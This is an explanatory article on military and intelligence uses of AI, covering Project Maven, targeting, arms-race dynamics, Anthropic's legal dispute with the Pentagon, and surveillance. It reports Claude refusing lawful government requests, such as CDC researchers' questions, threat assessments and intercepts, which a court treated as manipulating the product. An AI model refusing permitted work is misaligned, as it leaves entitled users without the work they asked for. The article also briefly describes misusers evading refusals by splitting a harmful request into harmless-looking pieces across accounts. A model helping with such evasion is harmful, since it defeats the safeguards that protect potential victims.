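# Military and intelligence uses of AI: arms races, reacting to misuse and anticipating danger

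## Military and intelligence AI, and the two kinds of arms race

Military and intelligence AI is software, most of it now built on machine learning, that armed forces and spy agencies use to interpret information, choose targets, steer weapons, and attack or protect computer networks. Much of this software is dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. Techniques that detect pedestrians in street photographs can also detect trucks in drone footage, and a language model that drafts office memos can draft operations orders. Armed forces have therefore acquired much of their AI from commercial firms, and the United States military now buys from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public.

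The term "arms race" can refer to states competing with one another for military advantage or to AI developers competing with people who misuse their models. Events in one race can speed up the other.

### The four main uses

Intelligence analysts can use AI to search drone video, since drones record far more than people can watch. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, applied computer vision (machine learning that recognises things in images) to this footage. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the programme's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said that the immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

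Target selection uses the same detections to judge whether an object, such as a truck, is worth striking. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* says that the Pentagon credits Maven with targeting support for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, and with locating hostile vessels in the Red Sea. The Pentagon is praising its own system, so this is decent evidence that Maven was used but weak evidence that it was accurate.

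An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. For example, a crew might launch a drone that stores a description of a tank towards a stretch of road. The drone circles until its sensors register a match, then dives at the target without anyone approving that strike.

Cyber operations attack or defend computer networks, and AI helps with both by finding flaws in software. *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of routers made by MikroTik. The team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, and MikroTik then released fixes. An attacker with the same findings could have tried to use them to break into the routers.

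### Where software enters the two cycles

Analysts and targeting staff both follow a set order of work. The agencies' own description, in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, has six steps:

1. Planning. Policymakers decide which questions matter, and those questions guide what the agencies collect.
2. Collection. Agencies gather raw material from satellites, intercepted signals, human sources and public records.
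3. Processing. Staff turn the raw material into something an analyst can use, for instance by decoding messages, translating broadcasts and preparing imagery.
4. Analysis. Analysts weigh the material, add context and write an assessment.
5. Dissemination. The finished assessment goes to the people who make decisions.
6. Evaluation. Agencies review the product and the process, in practice throughout the cycle.

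Software is used most at step three, because collection produces more than people can read or watch. Maven began there. Language models are now starting to be used at step four, where an analyst might ask one to summarise a few hundred reports. An analyst who has the reports at hand can challenge a bad summary, but has no chance to notice a truck that the software never flagged at step three. The steps are not always followed in order, since an impatient minister may want the raw intercept and skip the analysis.

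The targeting cycle is the series of steps a military follows to find, identify, approve, strike and assess a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, teach it as six phases. The table also shows where software can help.

| Phase | What people do | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The commander settles what the operation should achieve | Hardly at all |
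| 2. Target development and prioritization | Staff find candidate targets, establish what they are and rank them | Detecting objects, linking records, ranking candidates |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets to available weapons | Estimating effects and comparing options |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Laying out the options for approval |
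| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan the mission, confirm the target and strike | Route planning, tracking, guidance |
| 6. Targeting assessment | Staff judge whether the strike worked | Comparing images from before and after |

Some targets turn up too late for this schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, when there is time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, when there is not. Either kind of target can be moving or fixed. Dynamic targeting uses a faster sequence inside phase five. Italy, in a comment on the alliance's targeting doctrine published by NATO (2022), lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, and puts positive identification at the "fix" step. Software that finds and tracks things quickly is most attractive in this sequence, where the person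 who must check its output has the least time.

Air Force doctrine also holds that a target matters only to the extent that it enables something the enemy does. A sensor can detect a target's physical features, but its function in the enemy's system mostly cannot be observed directly, and working it out can involve a fair amount of speculation. So even a detector that always labels vehicles correctly does not establish that anyone should strike them. That judgement comes in phases two and four, and it draws on lawyers and operations staff as well as intelligence officers.

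### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes options, such as targets, for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", attacks without such approval once activated. Public debate often confuses the two, but the distinction depends on where the human decision falls and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. According to an A News account of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, some of these weapons use no AI at all, and the operator of a remotely operated drone may make every targeting decision.

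The point at which a human decides matters because the law of war requires judgements about particular attacks. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. With decision support, a commander can make those judgements about a specific building at a specific hour. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, about a type of object and an area, and may not know which target the weapon will hit or when.

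In practice the line is harder to see from outside, because governments seldom publish enough to show how much a human did in any one attack. A person who approves a long list of proposals at a few seconds each is formally in control but may have little real control. In 2017 Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. By 2024 Maven was supporting strikes, though according to the encyclopedia it has still not been developed into a weapon that fires on targets it has designated itself.

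### Two races

In a state arms race, rival states each increase a military capability because the other does. Two armies that both buy language models because the models are cheap and useful are not in an arms race, since neither is responding to the other.

American officials talk as if they were in an arms race. The White House's AI Action Plan, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), makes aggressive adoption of AI a condition of keeping "global military preeminence". The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Such statements show how one side justifies its spending, but not whether China or Russia is reacting to it, and officials asking for money have a reason to emphasize their rivals. The phrase "arms race" can also refer to commercial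 competition. When Cukor said in 2017 that "we are in an AI arms race", his example was the competition among the big internet companies.

The other race starts with misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or in violation of its developer's terms. People often disagree about whether a given military use counts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to sell them to the Pentagon without contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon held that it should be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

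In the misuse-defence race, attackers find a harmful use, defenders block it, attackers adapt, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a developer notices customers asking its model for code that breaks into bank servers, and makes the model refuse. The customers split the job into ten harmless-looking requests. Once the developer detects the pattern across requests, the customers spread them over ten accounts. Rival states in a military arms race try to match each other's arsenals, whereas the developer is trying to block each new method of misuse while keeping the product usable for everyone else.

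The state race can drive the misuse-defence race, for example by encouraging the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released. Chinese firms have distributed them widely abroad, and TechSpot reports that American officials increasingly treat open development at home as a strategic imperative. In May 2026 the Pentagon's new suppliers included Nvidia, which makes the open Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, a start-up working on open systems that had not yet released a model. If rivalry persuades both countries to publish stronger models, people who want to misuse them can download them too and strip out any safeguards. That would shorten the diffusion lag, the time between the first model with a capability and the capability's wide, uncontrolled availability. Nvidia's chief executive,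 Jensen Huang, argues that openness enhances safety and security. His argument has some force, since defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it to their own systems. Which effect is larger probably differs from one harmful use to another.

### Reaction, anticipation and the balance between them

Developers and governments can guard against misuse through reactive defence, by building a safeguard after a harmful use has appeared, or through anticipation, by identifying a plausible harmful use and preparing for it beforehand.

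European cyber work includes something close to both reaction and anticipation. CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stop the attacks it had already seen. This is reactive defence, and it helps everyone whose router had not already been compromised. ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, the emergency team for EU institutions, used several leading models to review 27 software projects. Help Net Security mentions no attack that prompted the review, so it looks like anticipation. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% as real.

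The value of that review depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. The 95% figure is encouraging for defenders, because false alarms take up maintainers' time, but nobody has a matching figure for attackers who use similar models on the same 27 projects and keep their findings secret. After finding a flaw, defenders must also write a fix and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. AI has no single offence-defence balance, because the balance can differ between drones and malware and can shift as models improve.

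### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He wrote that the department needed to keep an edge over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The team had the narrow task of automating part of the processing of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, and fitting its algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. Breaking Defense (2017) told its readers that the project was not SkyNet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. The team had only six members at the start, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its tools were in use against Islamic State within months, whereas most defence programmes take years.

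Cukor thought that the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us". One of them was Google, whose involvement became public in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which read in part "Google should not be in the business of war", according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). In May some resigned, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Google chose not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, less than seven years later.

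In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number of signatures later reached about a thousand. This time the management did not back down. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the change partly to layoffs, which have weakened employees' bargaining power, and partly to Google's competitors having signed similar terms. A former employee who had resigned over Maven added that the company had since shut down many of the internal channels that staff once used to organise. A Google researcher who opposed the deal conceded that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside a drone, but he worried about the precedent for later models.

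On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on classified networks. Some of the companies were still finalising details that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Most military personnel encounter commercial AI in a more mundane setting, the department's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared there for sensitive but unclassified data. On the portal, ChatGPT helps with planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

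Officials give different figures for how many people use the portal. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before the launch. The portal passed one million users within two months, and the May announcement put the total at 1.3 million. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September another senior official, James Mazol, said 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million did so nearly every day. That same week, Graham reported that the Pentagon's AI chief claimed more than 2 million users in a single week. Both September figures can be right only if the two officials were counting different things. Mazol's figures are more cautious, and they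 separate people who have tried the portal from people who rely on it. On his count, more than half the workforce has used GenAI.mil and roughly one person in six uses it daily, mostly for paperwork.

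## How AI research and commercial models reach armies and spy agencies

Most of the AI that soldiers and analysts use began as civilian work. It usually reaches them in four steps. First, researchers publish a method or a company builds a model. Engineers then adapt it with military data. Next, the armed forces test it and install it on their own networks. Finally, operators start using it, often inside software they already have. The original developer has a good deal of influence at the beginning but very little by the end.

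### From a photograph competition to drone video

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network (layers of simple calculations whose settings adjust to fit examples) on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It made far fewer mistakes than its rivals in that year's ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The three published their method. Other researchers extended it from naming the main object in a picture to drawing a box around every object, and many put their code and trained networks online.

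An army has to retrain an object detector built on ordinary photographs before using it on drone footage. The network has learned from pictures taken at ground level, where a truck has visible wheels, doors and a windscreen. From several kilometres up, a truck is a small pale rectangle. Engineers keep most of the trained network, because its early layers respond to edges and textures that occur in any image, and train it further on drone frames in which people have marked each truck by hand. The marking is slow, and it requires footage that outsiders do not have and people who can recognise the vehicles. The 2017 memo that founded Project Maven listed data labelling among its first tasks, ahead of finding the computing power and fitting the algorithms into existing programmes.

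The engineers then install the detector where the footage is, which may be a classified network or the drone itself. An analyst sees boxes drawn over the video and accepts or rejects them. These corrections can go back to the engineers as new training examples, so an army that has flown drones over a war for years has training data that others can't download.

Language models take a similar path, except that the company usually does the adapting. Judge Rita Lin described how the government came to use Claude in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence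 agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Before each new Claude model is deployed, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so some operators may be using it without dealing with Anthropic.

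### What is known about China

There is less public evidence about the Chinese military, and most of it concerns research rather than fielded systems. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built by training an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on records of military dialogue. Meta's licence barred military use at the time, but the company had no practical way to enforce that against people who already had the weights.

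*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points to Zhousidun, a labelled dataset of Chinese origin designed for training a detector to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither Zhousidun nor ChatBIT shows that a Chinese unit uses such a system in operations. Still, good labels are scarce and don't come with a downloaded civilian detector, so Zhousidun's makers had already done a difficult part of adapting one.

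### When publishing helps attackers

Both paths start with something that researchers or companies chose to release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether such a release will increase or reduce misuse, by weighing how much it helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

Attackers gain little from published research if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. They also gain little if they cannot understand the paper or lack the money, equipment and skills to use the method. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong groups that had just missed it, code helps weaker ones,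 and trained weights help anyone who could not afford the training.

The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether an effective defence exists, whether publication will lead more people to work on one, and how hard it would be to get the defence to everybody who needs it. Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against once published, since a programmer can often write a fix in weeks and computers can install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, building by building. Publishing designs for uranium centrifuges helps defenders even less, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

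Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, though researchers cannot use it to predict how much effect a particular paper will have.

In 2019, a University of Washington team built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, on the theory that defenders need to study what a propagandist could do. A government with its own AI researchers could probably have built something similar, so Grover gave it little. A small gang of fraudsters could not have built one, but could use Grover with far less effort once the team released the full weights, several months after the paper. The strongest defensive argument for release was that a model which writes fake articles can also help detect them. But when the team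 removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. Big platforms were also the defenders most likely to have already thought of using such a model for detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can change quickly.

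The framework fits armies less well, because it requires telling attackers from defenders, and two armies at war are both. Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside structural risks such as military instability. Their questions can still be applied to a published object detector. A major power could have developed one itself, so publication made the most difference to smaller armies and armed groups, which can label a few thousand frames but could not have invented the network. Shevlane and Dafoe observed in 2020 that there was no cheap, effective defence against drones attacking airports and oil facilities, since a drone can approach many different points from many directions. A published detector therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders, although the crew of an air-defence gun can use the same software to spot drones.

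### Small models and large ones

If published detectors matter most to groups with modest means, controls on the largest models may be aimed at the wrong thing. Gupta and Reddie make this argument about American policy, which they say has come to treat the computing power used to train a model as a measure of its danger. President Biden's executive order on AI set its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department expanded its export controls on chips and added controls on trained weights. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the January rule, and in December 2025 the Trump administration let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think the policy gave way so easily because officials had never defined the "weaponization"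 they were trying to prevent, so the debate became one about industry and trade.

Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from Ukraine, whose military is deploying models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie also argue that if a weapon worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one worth millions, the side with the expensive weapon loses even if it can bear each single loss. A small model that makes a cheap drone hit more often can therefore change a war more than a much larger model that does general work.

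Gupta and Reddie's claim that small models matter more seems right for recognising targets and steering a weapon in its last seconds. A detector on a drone has to run on a small computer, often without a radio link, and a large language model cannot. Project Maven also began with image recognition alone. Their other evidence supports the claim less well. They cite Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which Chinese firms trained on chips that complied with the export rules. Both are large language models, so they are evidence that Chinese firms can train such models despite the limits on chips, not that small models matter more.

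The argument is weaker for military uses of AI other than weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the two sides had fallen out, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The National Security Agency has begun deploying Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding flaws in software. The military evidently wants the big models for analysing reports, planning and writing code. Gupta and Reddie claim only that computing power is a poor substitute for testing what a system can do, not that it is irrelevant.

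One proposal would define weaponization by the intent to use a system for harm or military advantage, or by the system's immediate capability to cause either, and would have independent evaluators test systems on specific dangerous tasks. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets. This exemption protects ordinary research, but it may also cover many models that could be turned to military use, because military detectors are normally made by retraining civilian ones. The tests could catch the finished detector, but a foreign army would never submit it, and the published network it came from would pass.

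### What a seller can control

A company that sells access to a model keeps more control over it than one that publishes the weights, but how much more depends on where the model runs. The table compares the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov and an open-weight model. The details about Claude come from Lin's findings.

| What the developer can do | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on government systems | Open-weight model |
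|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Yes, before delivery | Yes, but users can train the refusals away |
| Monitor use | Yes, with automatic detection | No; the monitor's risk scores do not reach Anthropic | No |
| Step in while someone is misusing it | In some cases | No | No |
| Set rules on use | Yes, by contract | Yes, by contract, but cannot enforce them technically | Yes, by licence, with the same weakness |
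| Switch the model off | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic cannot update Claude Gov remotely. It has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon tests before approving. If the Pentagon broke the contract, Anthropic would learn about it from a leak, a news report or a contractor who talked.

Training is the exception, because refusals are part of a model's weights and stay with it wherever it is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused to answer some of its researchers' questions. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The two federal courts that heard Anthropic's case later drew opposite conclusions from the episode.

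### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's contract terms for Claude were looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons. Both bans were in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

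That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons for keeping the limits. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He presented both as judgements about how the models behave rather than about how to run military operations, and he repeatedly offered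 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also held that giving up the limits would betray the purpose for which it was founded.

The Pentagon objected on principle and on practical grounds. Hegseth did not think a supplier should have a veto over the armed forces, and Michael complained of terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also feared that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

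The quarrel got worse when an Anthropic executive, whom the court papers do not name, raised a question with a software vendor about Claude's use in a real operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Michael took the executive's question as Anthropic questioning a use that its own terms plainly allowed. Lin found that the record does not show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection.

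Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

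On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under section 3252 of Title 10, which covers national-security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two places because challenges under the 2018 supply-chain act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation during the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

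Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company openly insisting on its contract terms did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left "trust" as its remaining ground. Lin thought the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage, since it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before banning them and was now discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes,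 but objected to the penalties it added.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit went the other way, upholding the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That section refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it is manipulating how the product works. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motives. He relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests, and on the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when they needed it. The refusals involved threat assessments, classified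 documents and intercepted messages that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that section 4713 requires malicious intent, as section 3252 does, so neither law covered Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The argument relies on the position of "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, because a general phrase at the end of a list often takes its meaning from the items before it. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always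 imply bad intent. It also gave the government the benefit of the doubt where the text was unclear, because the case concerned national security.

The majority's practical worry has some substance, since an officer cannot know in advance which lawful request a model will refuse. But this is true of every commercial language model trained to refuse some requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether the same reasoning would extend to a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer that had not paid. The statute does require the secretary to find first that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority thought he had shown this, but Lin, applying the other statute's similar requirement to the same facts, found nothing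 in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if possible with all its judges. Anthropic argued in its petition that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one likely because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases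 are a small sample, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling should also help Anthropic.

For now, Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider government ban, but the section 4713 designation stands. Contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. RedState's list of permitted uses contradicts him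 on weapons development.

### Congress, companies and the terms others accepted

Both Hegseth and Amodei accepted that the military, not its suppliers, makes military decisions. They disagreed about what should happen where the law sets no rule. One answer is that Congress should set the limits and companies should sell within them, because voters can remove legislators but not chief executives. A statute also binds every supplier, whereas one company's refusal mostly sends the buyer to a competitor, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic in February. A company can also drop its own policy, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

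This answer depends on Congress acting, and until it does, "any lawful use" permits whatever the law has not yet addressed. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. A team of analysts might examine a few hundred people, while a model could examine millions. The law would be the same, but a shortage of analysts would no longer limit the surveillance. Amodei's point about weapons is different because it concerns whether a product works, which a manufacturer usually knows better than a legislator. It might be reasonable to leave surveillance to Congress and let companies refuse uses for which their product is not ready. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit's majority left the matter with the executive. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

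Other developers, including Google, accepted the clause or something close to it. Since Hegseth's order applies to every AI contract, the other companies that signed in May 2026 presumably took similar terms, but they have published little. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so the memo is not good evidence about how the layer works. If it is a technical filter, OpenAI has replaced a written promise with a software barrier, and its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the Pentagon can switch it off. Meta had banned military use of Llama, but made an exception for American defence agencies in November 2024, after the Chinese work on ChatBIT had come to light.

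None of these agreements settles how a company trains its model, so Gemini or ChatGPT may still refuse a lawful request from an officer. On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of section 4713, that would also seem to count as manipulating the product. If the Pentagon had a dispute with Google or OpenAI, it could try to exclude them on the same ground.

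## AI in intelligence gathering and surveillance

Mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit, depends less on collecting new data than on analyzing existing data with little staff time. An intercepted call does little harm if nobody listens to it, and agencies have never had the staff to listen to most of the calls they intercept. Using a model to read every transcript removes that protection, even without new interceptions.

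### What software does at each stage

Suppose an agency intercepts 100,000 phone calls a day and employs 200 linguists who can each listen to 50, so they hear only 10,000 of the calls. Doubling collection would not increase that number. If software instead transcribed every call and ranked the calls by relevance, the linguists could spend the same time on much more useful ones. Extra collection still matters where an agency has no source at all, but elsewhere improving analysis usually helps more.

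Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and a translation model puts the text into the analyst's language. Analysts can search a transcript and read it faster than they can listen to the call. Accuracy depends on the training data. The Israeli army's language-model team found that existing models could handle standard Arabic, the language of official speeches, but not the dialects people speak on the phone, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. An officer who doesn't know Arabic cannot tell when the software has misheard a word, so the mistake carries into later analysis.

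Triage means deciding what a person should look at first. A keyword list is the simplest tool, but it will flag a conversation in which someone calls a bad film a bomb. A classifier learns from calls that analysts have already marked as relevant or irrelevant, and then scores new ones. A language model can answer a written question about a call, such as whether the speakers are arranging to move weapons. Any of these tools can miss relevant calls without anyone noticing, because nobody reviews the calls ranked lowest.

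Image analysis software can identify objects in pictures, as Project Maven does in drone video. Software can also compare satellite pictures of an airfield from different days and detect, for example, that six aircraft are no longer there.

Linking joins records about the same person, who may appear as a phone number in one database, a car registration in another and a misspelt name in a third. Ori Goshen co-founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose employees worked on the army's model as reservists. He considers linking the main benefit of language models for intelligence agencies. An officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met instead of searching each source separately.

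Finally, language models can draft intelligence assessments. The CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing open-source information, and British agencies are developing their own models. Language models sometimes invent facts, and Goshen concedes that this could lead to mistakes if officers rely on the models blindly. A careful agency would make the model cite an underlying report for each claim so that an analyst can check it.

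### Working out who wrote something

Agencies often hold text without knowing who wrote it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer facts that a writer never stated. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

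For the main test, the researchers took 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes, including age, income and location, wherever they could infer them. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time. The researchers did not check the labels with the Reddit users, so this figure measures agreement with their own judgement. The labelling took people roughly 112 hours, and the researchers estimated that a model could do the work at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. Even after a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4's guess matched the location label about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

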